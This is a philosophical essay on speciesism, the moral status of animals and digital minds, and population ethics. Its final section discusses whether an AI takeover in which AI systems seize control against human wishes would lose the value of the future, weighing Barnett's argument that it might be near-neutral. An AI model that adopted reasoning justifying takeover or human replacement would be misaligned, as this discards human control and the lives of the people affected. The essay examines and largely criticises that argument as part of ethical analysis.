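Caviola, Kahane and their co-authors also ran the two comparisons with unusual humans. In one, 103 participants considered the vaccine dilemma. Some read about chimpanzees whose cognitive capacities were high for animals, and others read about humans so cognitively impaired that they were less capable than chimpanzees. Participants' ratings of each group's capacities matched these descriptions, but they still thought it more wrong to sacrifice the humans.

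In the other comparison, 203 participants considered sacrificing either puppies with an extremely high capacity for pleasure and pain or patients in a persistent vegetative state, who had permanently lost the ability to feel pleasure or pain. The average rating was 3.80 for the puppies and 3.10 for the patients, so participants again gave the humans more protection.

Mental capacities still matter to people. Participants were more reluctant to harm animals they believed were more able to think or suffer. The 0.7-point gap between puppies and patients is also less than half the gap between dogs and ordinary humans in the first study, though this comparison is only suggestive because the samples were separate.

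The unusual humans also differ from the animals in ways the descriptions didn't remove. A patient in a vegetative state may have a family who still hope for a recovery, and may once have had strong views about what doctors could do to their body. Caviola and colleagues found that people favoured humans even when they felt more socially connected to the animals. That makes the participants' own attachments a less likely explanation, but they may still have considered the patient's family. Kahane and Caviola can't rule out that some other morally valuable property explains the results, though they think species membership is a simpler explanation. They are probably right that species matters to people in itself, but we can't tell from the studies how much of the preference it accounts for.

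In a further study of 257 people, participants with more speciesist views also tended to be more racist (correlation 0.32) and more sexist (0.41). The researchers attribute this to a general belief that it is acceptable for stronger groups to dominate weaker ones. However, a correlation of 0.41 means that sexism accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in speciesism, so plenty of people must favour humans without being especially prejudiced against other people.

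### Suffering and death

Singer gives equal pains equal weight, but doesn't think all lives are equally valuable. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, found signs of a similar distinction in ordinary judgements. They asked 149 people to compare someone who kills random victims painlessly for fun with someone who tortures them briefly and lets them go. On a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse), the average was 3.00 for animal victims and 4.53 for human ones.

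This reversal didn't appear in their second study, in which 161 students judged 22 specific victims, including an ant, a police dog, a baby and a CEO. The students thought torture was worse than killing for all 11 animals and seven of the 11 humans. For the other four, an accountant, a CEO, a doctor and a teacher, they had no clear view on which was worse. They still judged killing to be worse relative to torture when the victim was human. They also did so when they thought the victim was better at thinking and planning, which may be why their answers about a baby resembled their answers about animals.

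In a third study of 163 students, one group compared killings and the other tortures. The possible victims were a person, an orangutan, a dog, a cow, an octopus, a pigeon and an ant. In both groups, students condemned the act more strongly if they thought the victim could feel more. For killing, a statistical model predicted their judgements far better if it also included whether the victim was human. For torture, including this did not improve the predictions, and the evidence favoured the model without it by about five to one.

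So people may be fairly close to species-neutral about suffering, and favour humans mostly when lives are at stake. But the effect was small, and the study had only one human victim. Using people's own estimates of what animals feel is also a problem. In the first vaccine study, participants with more speciesist views also thought that animals suffer less (a correlation of −0.40). If a preference for humans leads people to underestimate animal pain, a model that treats their estimates as unbiased will understate that preference.

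### Utilitarian answers and concern for animals

In 2017, the psychologists Laurent Bègue and Pierre-Jean Laine found that visitors to a French website who were more likely to give the utilitarian answer to the footbridge dilemma, pushing a man off the bridge to save others, were also more hostile to animals. This may be surprising, because utilitarians since Bentham have mostly defended animals.

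Jaquet and colleagues suspected that some of these people were just less bothered by harm. They gave 427 Americans ten pairs of dilemmas like the one about the driver, along with three questionnaires about animals. Participants who approved of more of the beneficial sacrifices tended to have less regard for animals, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.39. But some participants approved of sacrifices that did more harm than good. When the researchers excluded everyone who had done so more than three times out of ten, the correlations fell to between 0.00 and 0.16.

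The researchers chose this exclusion during the analysis, and it removed over a third of the sample. The average participant had approved of a third of the supposedly pointless harms, so perhaps some of the dilemmas were less clear than the researchers intended. Their second study is useful because it used different dilemmas and a new sample of 234 people. They again measured how approving of sacrifices related to attitudes to animals, and found almost no correlation (0.00 to 0.02).

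The second study also covered utilitarian judgements that don't involve sacrificing anyone. People who thought it more wrong to keep money that could save strangers had slightly more regard for animals, but the correlation was significant on only one of the three questionnaires. Lack of empathy predicted disregard for animals better than any of these judgements did. There is little sign that ordinary people who accept one utilitarian conclusion also accept species-neutrality, even though philosophers may derive it from utilitarianism in a few steps.

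### Children and adults

Children favour humans over animals much less than adults do. Kahane and Caviola describe a study they conducted with Wilks and Bloom, in which 249 American children aged 6 to 10 and 224 adults chose between saving one human and saving various numbers of dogs or pigs. Given a choice between one human and 100 dogs, 61 per cent of adults saved the human, while 71 per cent of children saved the dogs. When the choice was between one human and one dog, 35 per cent of children saved the dog.

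When choosing between one human and a hundred pigs, more than 77 per cent of adults saved the human, while 53 per cent of children saved the pigs. Only 18 per cent of the children saved one pig over one human, about half the share who saved one dog over one human. Children therefore already distinguish between pets and farm animals, although Caviola and colleagues note that dogs and pigs have similar intelligence and emotional capacities.

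Children and adults had broadly similar views about how much humans and animals can think and feel, so something else must explain why adults favour humans more strongly. Kahane and Caviola suggest that a strong preference for humans develops late, probably in adolescence, as children notice the conflict between caring about animals and eating them. They cite evidence that meat-eaters express more speciesist beliefs after reading ethical arguments for vegetarianism than after reading health arguments.

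That is plausible, but the study included no adolescents and didn't follow anyone over time. The children may also belong to a generation that will care more about animals as adults. As people grow up, they also learn things that could be good reasons to save a human, such as how many others depend on that person and what that person still hopes to do. The results are evidence that people learn much of their preference for humans, but they aren't evidence that people are wrong to learn it.

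### Digital humans and doubts about sentience

Digital minds would be computer systems with thoughts and perhaps feelings of their own. Researchers can use the idea to vary what a mind is made of while keeping everything else the same. In one online experiment, 400 Americans imagined "digital humans", complete computer simulations of human bodies and brains. They were told that digital humans would have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. They then rated digital humans and chimpanzees on scales where 100 meant the same as a typical human.

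Next, each participant had a four-round conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model tried to persuade them that harming either a chimpanzee or a digital human is as bad as harming a typical human. Afterwards, participants could change their ratings. The table shows the ratings for the being each participant discussed.

| | Chimpanzees before | Chimpanzees after | Digital humans before | Digital humans after |
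|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badness of harming one | 83.9 | 87.6 | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| Capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| Intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 80.3 |

At first, participants thought harming a digital human was less than half as bad as harming a biological one. But they didn't fully accept the premise that the digital humans could suffer, rating their capacity to do so at 53.7 rather than 100. The researchers think the low concern for digital humans mostly reflects this doubt about sentience rather than prejudice against computers.

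Doubt about sentience seems to explain only part of the gap in badness ratings between digital humans and chimpanzees. Across all the ratings, each extra point of capacity to suffer went with about 0.65 extra points of badness. Digital humans were rated 34 points below chimpanzees on capacity to suffer, which would lower their badness rating by about 22 points, and their higher intelligence would raise it by about two. By this rough calculation, doubt about sentience accounts for a gap of 20 points, about half the actual gap of nearly 40. The true proportion could be higher, because imprecise ratings tend to make such relationships look weaker than they are. The rest may be a preference for biological beings, or something else, such as the thought that a simulation could be restored from a backup.

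The conversation raised the badness rating for digital humans by 12.5 points. We would expect about half of that increase from the rise in their perceived capacity to suffer. The total is a large change for a short conversation, but participants saw their earlier answers, had just heard a one-sided argument and could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers thought this likely explained some or much of the effect. They planned to question the same people again a month later, which would better show whether anyone had really changed their mind.

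### What surveys find about sentient AI

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies moral concern for animals and AI, has asked Americans about AI since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report results from 2021 and 2023, with 3,500 responses in total. About 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. In a supplementary survey in 2023, 69 per cent supported banning the development of sentient AI.

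The newest published wave is from late 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66 per cent of those with an opinion supported a ban, up from 62 per cent in the main 2023 survey and 58 per cent in 2021. The earlier figure of 69 per cent is not comparable. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave in 2025, but the institute doesn't seem to have published the results yet.

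In the 2024 wave, 17 per cent of participants believed that sentient AI already existed, 45 per cent believed it didn't and 38 per cent weren't sure. This uncertainty makes it hard to say what supporters of a ban on sentient AI want. Some may fear that sentient AI would be dangerous, and others that people would mistreat it. Someone who fears mistreatment could consistently support both a ban and legal rights for any sentient AI built anyway.

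The institute put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where many researchers recruit participants. Only 57 per cent of them supported a ban, and they also expressed less moral concern for AI than the 1,099 people in the main sample. Many more of them had talked with an AI system or robot (64 per cent, compared with 29 per cent of the main sample). But neither this nor their age, income or politics explained much of the difference in concern. The experiment on digital humans also recruited through Prolific, so its low ratings may understate the concern of the wider public.

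Opinion could change considerably as AI systems become more lifelike. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 50 experts forecast what proportion of citizens will believe that digital minds should have basic protection from harm. The median forecast was 50 per cent, but answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Experts who expected people to support protection thought that talking with systems that seem sentient would make people concerned for them, and that richer societies could more easily afford to protect them.

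### The untested question of replacement

No published study seems to have asked people directly whether it would be bad for happy AI systems to replace humanity. Ratings of how bad it is to harm a digital human don't show what people think about this, because someone can think it very wrong to harm such beings and still not want them to replace humanity. The zebra version of Parfit's question doesn't show it either, because in that scenario the zebras die out and don't replace anyone.

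A good test could borrow the design of the population studies and describe two distant civilisations of equal size, one of humans at welfare level 50 and the other of digital people at 80. Because both civilisations are distant, participants would not be asked to approve of their own replacement. Anyone who adds up welfare impartially, and accepts the description, should prefer the digital civilisation. Researchers would need to ask separately whether participants believed digital people could feel anything. They could then add a version in which the digital people replace the humans, either by killing them or after the humans freely decide to have no more children. Comparing the answers would help distinguish a preference for human lives from an objection to how the humans are replaced.

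## Whether preferring humans is a bias or a reason

In one of the vaccine experiments, many participants thought that saving enough humans could justify killing ten people, but that saving any number of pigs could not. A theory that only adds up welfare implies that saving enough pigs could justify it too, so either these participants are mistaken or the theory is wrong.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel discusses a similar clash in The New York Review of Books. Singer argues that if you must ruin your shoes to save a child from drowning in a pond, you must also give up most of your luxuries to save children far away. Most people accept that they must save the child in the pond but balk at giving up their luxuries. Perhaps Singer's principle is right and people are selfish. Perhaps it is wrong, and a better principle would explain why the child in the pond is different. Or perhaps it correctly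 describes what morality requires, but people have other reasons that can outweigh morality. In his later writings, Singer favours this last answer, with some ambivalence.

Putting humans first could be a failing, evidence that species-neutrality is false, or a loyalty that people are permitted to act on even if species-neutrality is true.

### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought the impartial theory was at fault. *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published after his death, distinguishes the claim that humans are more important absolutely from the claim that they are more important to us. Williams thought nothing could be important absolutely, because the universe has no point of view. People who put humans first are therefore not overrating humanity's place in the universe.

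Critics answer that "she's human" is as bad a reason as "he's white". Williams replies that racists have rarely relied on race alone. When they had to justify themselves, they falsely claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. But when we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without needing to know anything else about them or to add that humans have language and literature.

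Williams admits that this leaves open whether the preference is a prejudice. His more important argument is that Singer's alternative has no better foundation. Singer thinks it is usually worse to kill a person than another animal because persons are aware of themselves and their future. Williams asks why self-awareness should matter if being human doesn't. If it matters because we value it, then being human matters too, since we also value that. If it matters because a world containing it is simply better, the argument again relies on value that doesn't depend on our point of view, and it is unclear why we should have more of that value than insects, whose variety is at least as amazing.

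Singer would say that what ultimately matters is how well or badly things go for sentient beings. Many utilitarians picture an ideal observer who is aware of everyone's suffering and cares about all of it equally. Williams thinks that even a few seconds of being this observer would be unbearable, and that anyone who acted on the experience would destroy the planet. In his view, we have to care more about some suffering than other suffering to stay sane. He thinks we can and should extend our sympathy to animals, but as part of a human outlook.

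Williams then imagines benevolent aliens who are much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our customs. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams says the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, an idea we already use all the time. We have never had to spell it out because no other species on Earth can argue with us.

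Finally, suppose that the aliens are fair and well informed, and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until they remove us. People who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If they felt reluctant, they couldn't rule out that their reluctance was another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

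### Singer's answer and Williams's defenders

Singer answered in 2009 that he would be "on the side that does what is right". He compared Williams's loyalty to humans to the attitude of "my tribe right or wrong", which people can also take towards their country or race. If belonging to the same group were a good enough reason to reject a fair judgement, white people could have used it to reject the abolition of slavery.

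Williams invites this reply by comparing the resisters to an ethnic group, such as the Basques, defending its identity. He knows that lies and violence often accompany such loyalties. But a Basque can refuse to be absorbed into a larger nation without thinking that a Basque's pain matters more than anyone else's, or that Basques may enslave their neighbours. Such limited loyalty could justify resisting the aliens without justifying slavery or factory farming. Williams himself says opponents of speciesism often have a point about how we treat animals.

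Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams while finding the arguments against factory farming entirely convincing. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects to Williams that racists could appeal to race alone, just as Williams appeals to humanity. Grau answers that Williams was describing how people actually reason, not how they might. That is true, but it doesn't help much, because racists who stopped giving other reasons and appealed to race alone would be no less prejudiced.

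Savulescu also asks us to imagine discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind, which suggests biological species isn't what we care about. Grau replies that Williams relies on the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics, and that our silicon neighbours would still count as human in this sense. This is a good answer to the charge that species is an arbitrary category. But it means loyalty to humanity might extend to digital people who had grown up among us, so it might not be a reason to prefer biological humans.

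Singer and Savulescu both object that Williams's ideal observer notices only suffering. An observer who also felt everyone's happiness might be glad the planet exists. Grau doubts this and cites a scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha says he would not torture one child to death to make everyone else happy. Grau thinks that so much suffering would overwhelm any sane being, however much joy came with it. Even if he is right, an impartial person doesn't need to feel everyone's pain, just as a health minister can give equal weight to a thousand patients' broken legs without feeling any of them.

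Grau is more persuasive when he says that a concern for sentience or rationality has no firmer foundation than a concern for humanity. But the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that critics don't need the universe's point of view either, because they can judge from a human point of view that humans are not more important. If both points are right, Williams has shown that putting humans first can be as reasonable a starting point as impartiality, but not that it is better.

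### Kagan on those who could have been persons

Kagan thinks Singer has only an intuition to support his view, and he doubts that most people are speciesists. In a lecture published in 2016, he observed that Superman comes from another planet, yet hardly anyone would give his interests less weight. Kagan suggests that people care about persons, meaning rational, self-aware beings of any species.

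Some humans will never be persons in this sense because of an injury or a genetic condition. Kagan proposes that they still matter more than animals with similar abilities because they could have been persons. He calls this view modal personism, where "modal" refers to what is possible.

Kagan's view fits the experiments described earlier, in which participants gave more protection to severely impaired humans than to more capable chimpanzees, and to patients in a vegetative state than to very sensitive puppies. The impaired humans could have been persons and the patients presumably once were, so his view predicts the same answers as the explanation that people care about species. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask about a severely impaired member of an intelligent alien species.

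It is harder to see why someone's pain should matter more now because they could have been a person. Somebody who could have been king if his parents had married doesn't have a king's rights. Perhaps a pig could also have been a person with enough genetic engineering, so Kagan has to explain why more distant possibilities count for less. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* agrees with him that people can favour humans without being prejudiced, but reports that many philosophers find his argument for this deeply unsatisfactory.

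Kagan's view also gives no reason to prefer humans to Williams's aliens, who are persons too. The same goes for AI systems, if any of them are persons.

### Weighting welfare by connectedness

A recent theory justifies partiality without mentioning species at all. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that a rational agent should value everyone's welfare in proportion to how connected they are to that agent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and designed the theory for AI systems as well as people. For an agent u, the value of an outcome is

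S = Σ c(i) × w(i),

where w(i) is the welfare of individual i and c(i) is i's connectedness to u. An egoist sets c at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else. A utilitarian gives everyone the same c.

Hendrycks thinks of a person as a pattern of information, including memories, values and relationships, parts of which other people also carry. Someone's connectedness to that person is the share of the pattern they carry, with credit for each piece split equally among all its carriers. Suppose Ann's pattern contains 100 units. If only she and her husband share memories worth 10 units, each gets credit for 5, which gives him a connectedness to her of 0.05. If a billion people share her language, also worth 10 units, it adds only a ten-billionth to each speaker's connectedness.

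Hendrycks estimates these weights for a typical person, who gives her own welfare a weight of 0.577. The last column of the table shows how much welfare each individual would have to gain for it to matter as much to her as one unit for her child.

| Who gains | Connectedness | Gain that matches 1 unit for the child |
|---|---|---|
| Only child | 0.085 | 1 |
| Companion AI, if sentient | 0.070 | 1.2 |
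| Family dog | 0.0038 | 22 |
| Stranger from the same culture | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 11 billion |
| Stranger from another culture | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 135 billion |

Suppose she can give 10 units to her child, 15 to the companion AI she has shared much of her life with, 100 to the dog or 1,000 to a human stranger from her own culture. These options score 0.85, 1.05, 0.38 and 0.0000000075, so under Eigenism she should help the AI. A unit given to the AI counts about nine billion times as much as a unit given to the stranger. Eigenism therefore favours whoever is close to us, and favours humans only when they are closer.

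A community has a reason not to let unfamiliar AI systems replace it, however happy those systems would be, because they would carry little of its history. Hendrycks expects utilitarians to welcome such a replacement. He hopes instead that AI systems will build long relationships with particular people, so that protecting those people becomes part of the systems' own interest.

Hendrycks calls the weights illustrative and says that some of the inputs are guesses. But the weights for strangers are so small that the theory would have strange results even if the inputs were far off. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, doubts that one person's enjoyment of a meal matters more than feeding everyone in India. Under the weights in the table, that person's meal counts for about 650 times as much as giving an equal benefit to each of India's 1.4 billion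 people.

Hendrycks answers that strangers matter more when a policy helps many of them at once, so accepting some inconvenience to improve millions of lives can be rational. His own figures hardly support this, because if a person loses one unit under a policy that helps ten million strangers from her own culture, each stranger would have to gain about 7,700 units to make it worthwhile. He also says we have stronger reasons not to harm strangers, because we all benefit from living in a society that discourages cruelty. That may be true, but the case against cruelty then depends largely on how it harms the person who commits it.

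### Copies, added lives and other prejudices

Splitting the credit causes trouble when someone has copies. Adelstein imagines that Bob is being tortured and somebody creates a million copies of him, who are tortured too. He says that on this view the copies' torture would add nothing bad, because they would only divide Bob's weight among themselves.

The formula gives a slightly different answer. Suppose your best friend Bob has a weight of 0.02, all of it from memories that only the two of you share. His torture, at −100, counts as −2. The million copies would take over most of your own credit for those memories, which would raise the combined weight of all the Bobs to almost 0.04 and the total for their torture to about −4. Torturing a million more victims would therefore add about as much harm as torturing the first, which is hardly more believable than Adelstein's version.

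Added populations cause a similar problem. Hendrycks considers a community of N people with high welfare, which is joined by M strangers with low welfare. The strangers share only the generic part of the community's pattern, such as its language. If G is that part as a fraction of the whole, the value of the outcome changes by roughly

M / (N + M) × G × (newcomers' welfare − existing members' welfare).

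Suppose a billion people have welfare 100 and a tenth of their pattern is generic. The community's score starts at 100. Adding 99 billion AI systems at welfare 1 lowers it to about 90, and no number of additional systems like these would make up for the loss. Hendrycks presents this as a way to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

But whether the newcomers raise or lower the score depends only on whether they are better off than the existing members. If the billion people are at −100 and the 99 billion newcomers are at −90, the score rises from −100 to −99. Adelstein points out that this is the old flaw of the average view, on which adding miserable people can be an improvement. He also objects that the repugnant conclusion compares two worlds and doesn't imply that anyone should replace one with the other.

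Hendrycks says splitting the credit isn't essential to Eigenism. But without it, each barely happy stranger would add a tiny but fixed amount of value, so enough of them would outweigh any community and the repugnant conclusion would return.

Commenters on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also ask whether the weights mean people should favour their own sex, race or nation if they are more connected to it. One points out that the family dog gets about three quarters of the weight of all foreign strangers combined. Hendrycks answers that traits such as race give only negligible reasons to care about someone, because so many people share them. Adelstein replies that they should give no reason at all.

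A weight that is negligible compared with a child's can also decide a choice between strangers. Someone from the same culture counts for about twelve times as much as someone from another culture, so the weights favour saving one person from the same culture over eleven from another. Hendrycks can deny that this is racism, since culture isn't race, but it is a strong form of nationalism.

### Worth more, or merely one's own

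People who prefer humans may be claiming that human welfare is worth more than the welfare of other beings, or that humans are permitted to favour their own kind even though human welfare is worth no more. Only the first claim contradicts an impartial axiology.

In the earlier example, the human civilisation has a welfare level of 50 and the equally large digital one has 80. Someone who gives digital welfare half the weight of human welfare scores the digital civilisation at 40 and ranks the human one higher. This ranking is a claim about which outcome is better, so it should be true for everyone, and digital people who preferred their own civilisation would be mistaken. Williams can't accept it, because it makes humans more important from every point of view.

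Someone else might agree that the digital civilisation is better but think that humans may refuse to make way for it. In 1982 Samuel Scheffler defended a prerogative of this kind, which lets people give their own interests extra weight, up to a limit. If humanity together may count its own welfare ten times, it can treat its 50 units of welfare as 500 and refuse to make way for a digital civilisation with 80, even though the digital civilisation is still impartially better.

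Such a permission protects humanity only up to a limit. If the digital civilisation were a thousand times as large, its 80,000 would outweigh the 500. A defender could remove the limit, but then humans could let any number of others suffer for a small benefit to themselves. Adding a side-constraint against killing is more plausible. It would forbid the aliens from killing us, though it wouldn't stop humans from dying out by choice.

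If humans are permitted to favour humans, then aliens and digital people are also permitted to favour their own kind. Williams quotes the philosopher Max Stirner, who wrote that a tiger attacking him is in the right and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down. An impartial standard might at least give an answer that both sides could accept. The permission also leaves people free to give up their own place in the world for something better, but not anyone else's.

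Hendrycks compares Scheffler's permission to a "hall pass" and wants partiality to be the ideal itself. In his theory, each agent has a different ranking of outcomes, and no neutral ranking underlies them. He and Williams deny that we should judge from an impartial point of view, so they don't claim that human welfare is worth more from that point of view.

The experiments on species mostly can't show which kind of partiality people have in mind. Participants judge whether it is right to kill ten pigs or ten humans, and they could favour the humans for either reason.

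### Explaining the preference away

If we can explain a moral judgement without assuming it is true, perhaps we should trust it less. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Singer used one in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), drawing on Greene's brain-imaging studies of people considering trolley problems. Our ancestors could only attack each other at close range, so humans evolved a strong aversion to pushing and hitting, but not to pulling switches. Singer thinks this history gives us no reason to believe that pushing someone is worse than pulling a switch. He would set the aversion aside and keep the judgement that five deaths are worse than one.

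Caviola and Greene imagine a friend in the footbridge dilemma who phones for advice. Nobody would ask her whether she would have to push the man by hand or could open a trapdoor. They suggest that our resistance to impartiality may have a similarly irrelevant source, because evolution made us favour ourselves and those close to us for reasons unrelated to morality. People favour their own group even when psychologists sort them by something as trivial as which colours they like.

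This argument is weaker against partiality than against the aversion to pushing. On reflection, almost everyone agrees that using a trapdoor instead of pushing makes no moral difference, but many people still think it matters whether a child is their own. Caviola and Greene acknowledge that science can't show that a feature is morally irrelevant without a value judgement. In a dispute about partiality, the two sides disagree about that judgement.

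Evolution may also be the wrong explanation for much of the preference for humans over animals, since children have it much less than adults do. Kahane and Caviola suggest that the preference grows out of the conflict between liking animals and eating them. That explanation, if correct, would be more damaging, because it would make the preference a convenient excuse for eating animals.

Impartial principles rest on intuitions too. Greene's own account of utilitarian reasoning starts from premises such as "happiness is good" and "suffering is bad". Evolution can easily explain these beliefs, because animals that minded pain were better at avoiding injury. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a belief, we would have to give up "suffering is bad" along with "my child comes first", and utilitarians would have no value to aggregate. Singer and de Lazari-Radek can answer that evolution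 doesn't easily explain equal concern for strangers. This helps defend impartiality, but not the belief that welfare matters.

Hare hoped to derive impartiality from the meaning of moral words, without relying on intuitions. Nagel calls this a very weak foundation, because Hare also thought that nobody is rationally required to make moral judgements at all. A rich man could admit that he would want help if he were starving, and add that he doesn't care whether his conduct is "wrong" in Hare's sense.

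### Adjusting principles and judgements together

In reflective equilibrium, a method named by Rawls, when a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, we revise whichever we are less sure of. A good debunking argument is then a reason to be less sure of a judgement, but isn't always enough to reject it.

The case of the aliens shows how this might work. Many people are inclined to believe all of the following:

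- Equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.
- We ought always to bring about the outcome with the most welfare.
- Humans may resist aliens who want to remove them to make a world with more welfare.

These beliefs can't all be true. Singer rejects the right to resist, and someone who thinks human welfare is worth more rejects equal weight. It seems better to reject the duty to always bring about the most welfare. Most moral theories already do, and we can still give an animal's pain its full weight without it. Someone who is surer of the duty than of the right to resist will disagree.

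The method doesn't guarantee that people will reach the same conclusions. McMahan has argued that we have reason to want carnivorous species to die out, if this could happen without causing more harm than it prevents. Williams found the idea of policing nature crazy. Humans refuse to eat their dead, even though a corpse can't suffer. McMahan grants that this is hard to justify if only an individual's own characteristics matter, and asks whether we should doubt the practice or the theory. Grau suspects that such disagreements come from different sensibilities, which argument may never reconcile.

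A set of beliefs can be consistent and still be bad. One forum commenter remarks that impartial utilitarianism would have required slave owners to free their slaves, a conclusion they wouldn't have liked. We therefore can't reject a principle just because its conclusions are unwelcome to the people who benefit from ignoring it. The impossibility theorems also show that, at least in population ethics, we will have to give up something that seems obvious.

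### What public opinion can settle

Public opinion might be evidence about which outcomes are better. It might also deserve weight in policy whether or not it is right. Surveys give much weaker support to the claim that the public is right about value than to the claim that policy should take its views into account.

An answer is weak evidence if the person misunderstood the question or hadn't thought about it. Many people changed their minds about extinction after a short reminder about the long term, so their first answers are poor evidence of how bad extinction would be. A larger sample doesn't correct errors that everyone shares, such as neglecting the number of victims.

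People's democratic claim to decide something doesn't depend on their deciding correctly. If the people of a valley vote against a dam that would do more good than harm, an engineer who thinks they are wrong can try to persuade them, but she has no right to build it anyway. Showing that evolution explains their attachment to the valley wouldn't give her that right.

Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for an AI that feels pleasure thousands of times more intense than any human's. He thinks this would betray the community whose shared pattern the mayor is supposed to protect. A simpler reason against the sale is that the parks belong to the people of Chicago, who elected the mayor to look after them. Residents can object without taking a view on how much the AI's pleasure is worth.

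The public's right to decide has limits, because many of those affected can't vote. Williams observes that animals will never speak for themselves, so humans will always have to act as their trustees. Future people and digital minds, if there are any, also depend on others to represent them. A majority can therefore have a strong claim to decide whether anyone may create sentient AI, but a much weaker claim to decide that people may torture it. In American surveys, a majority supports a ban on sentient AI, which gives legislators a reason to consider one even if digital welfare counts as much as ours.

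Still, a survey differs from a vote because its participants have usually heard no debate and may not expect their answers to have any effect. Even in a vote, one country's citizens have no authority to give up the future of everyone else. If anybody could authorise the replacement of humanity, it would have to be a far larger group than the staff of an AI company or the citizens of a single state.

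## Whether an AI takeover would lose the value of the future

An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, might leave a vast civilisation running even if no human survived. Someone who adds up welfare without regard to species therefore can't assume that a takeover and a catastrophe that ended all life on Earth would be equally bad. How bad a takeover would be depends on what the AI systems would do with the future and on whether anyone in it would be happy.

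### Astronomical waste

Many effective altruists still rely on an argument Bostrom published in 2003 when they prioritize extinction risk. Stars are burning energy that could be supporting people. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies means losing about a hundred trillion potential lives, even if all the settlers were ordinary biological humans. He called this loss astronomical waste.

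Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their priority "number one, two, three and four", even though the argument above seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. If a civilisation among the stars would last a billion years, delaying it by ten years loses a hundred-millionth of its value, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth. It would therefore be worth waiting up to ten million years to remove that point of risk.

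Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limits its potential. This definition doesn't mention humans. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an essay attacking utilitarians in the AI industry, Hendrycks writes that researchers at Bostrom's former institute sometimes used the term "hx-risk" for threats specifically to humans. If happy AI systems replaced everyone and settled the galaxy, humans would have lost everything, but the potential of intelligent life might be intact.

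The usual longtermist case for delaying advanced AI treats a takeover as an existential catastrophe. Delay would give researchers more time to make AI systems safe. If a ten-year delay lowered the risk of takeover by one percentage point, then by Bostrom's arithmetic the benefit would be a million times as large as the loss from the delay.

### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, who has written about this on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the usual case passes over the difference between an asteroid and a takeover. His objection has three premises:

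1. An AI takeover would leave a civilisation standing, run by AI systems.
2. The members of that civilisation may have welfare.
3. Equal amounts of welfare count equally, whatever the species or material of those who have it.

If all three are true, a takeover need not lose most of the value of the future. Anyone who thinks it would be as bad as an asteroid impact has to show that an AI-led future would contain much less welfare than a human-led one. Barnett has seen few serious attempts to show this. He suspects that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species, which impartial utilitarians are supposed to reject.

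He finds it plausible that an AI-led future would be as good as a human-led one, but he doesn't claim that it would be. He also thinks that if AI systems killed the people alive at the time, it would be terrible for those people.

If a human-led future is worth 1 and an AI-led one is worth r, a takeover loses 1 − r. The table applies this to the earlier estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives.

| Value of the AI-led future (r) | Loss from takeover, in good lives |
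|---|---|
| −1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0 | 10¹⁶ |
| 0.5 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.999 | 10¹³ |
| 1 | none |
| 2 | a gain of 10¹⁶ |

If r = 0.5, Barnett's premises are all true, but the loss is still 625,000 times the present population, and even at r = 0.999 it is more than a thousand times. A ten-year delay that lowered the risk of takeover by one percentage point would do more good than harm unless r were above 1 or within a millionth of it. So it isn't enough for Barnett to show that AI systems could live good lives.

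If r is above 1, the takeover's effect on the future is a gain on the total view, which has an alarming implication. On this view, killing all 8 billion people alive today would be less than a millionth as bad as losing 10¹⁶ future lives. An r of 1.000001 would therefore be enough to make the takeover, killings included, better on this view than a future in which humans stay in charge.

Barnett concludes that preventing a takeover is "plausibly approximately neutral" for a total utilitarian. But with stakes this large, it could be close to neutral only if the expected value of r were extraordinarily close to 1. Barnett mainly shows that we don't know whether it is above or below 1. A total utilitarian who agrees with him should regard this as one of the most important questions there is, and should be reluctant to let a takeover happen before it is answered.

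The comparison is also between human and AI leaders, rather than between biological and digital inhabitants. Bostrom's larger estimates of future lives assume that most people will live in computers. A human-led future could contain trillions of happy digital people, so their happiness alone gives no reason to prefer a future led by AI.

### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

AI systems might not be conscious, in which case hedonists would value a galaxy full of them no more than an empty one. Barnett replies that most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information rather than what it is made of, and that many effective altruists accept such theories. He adds that consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Humans and octopuses both appear to have it, yet their last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago.

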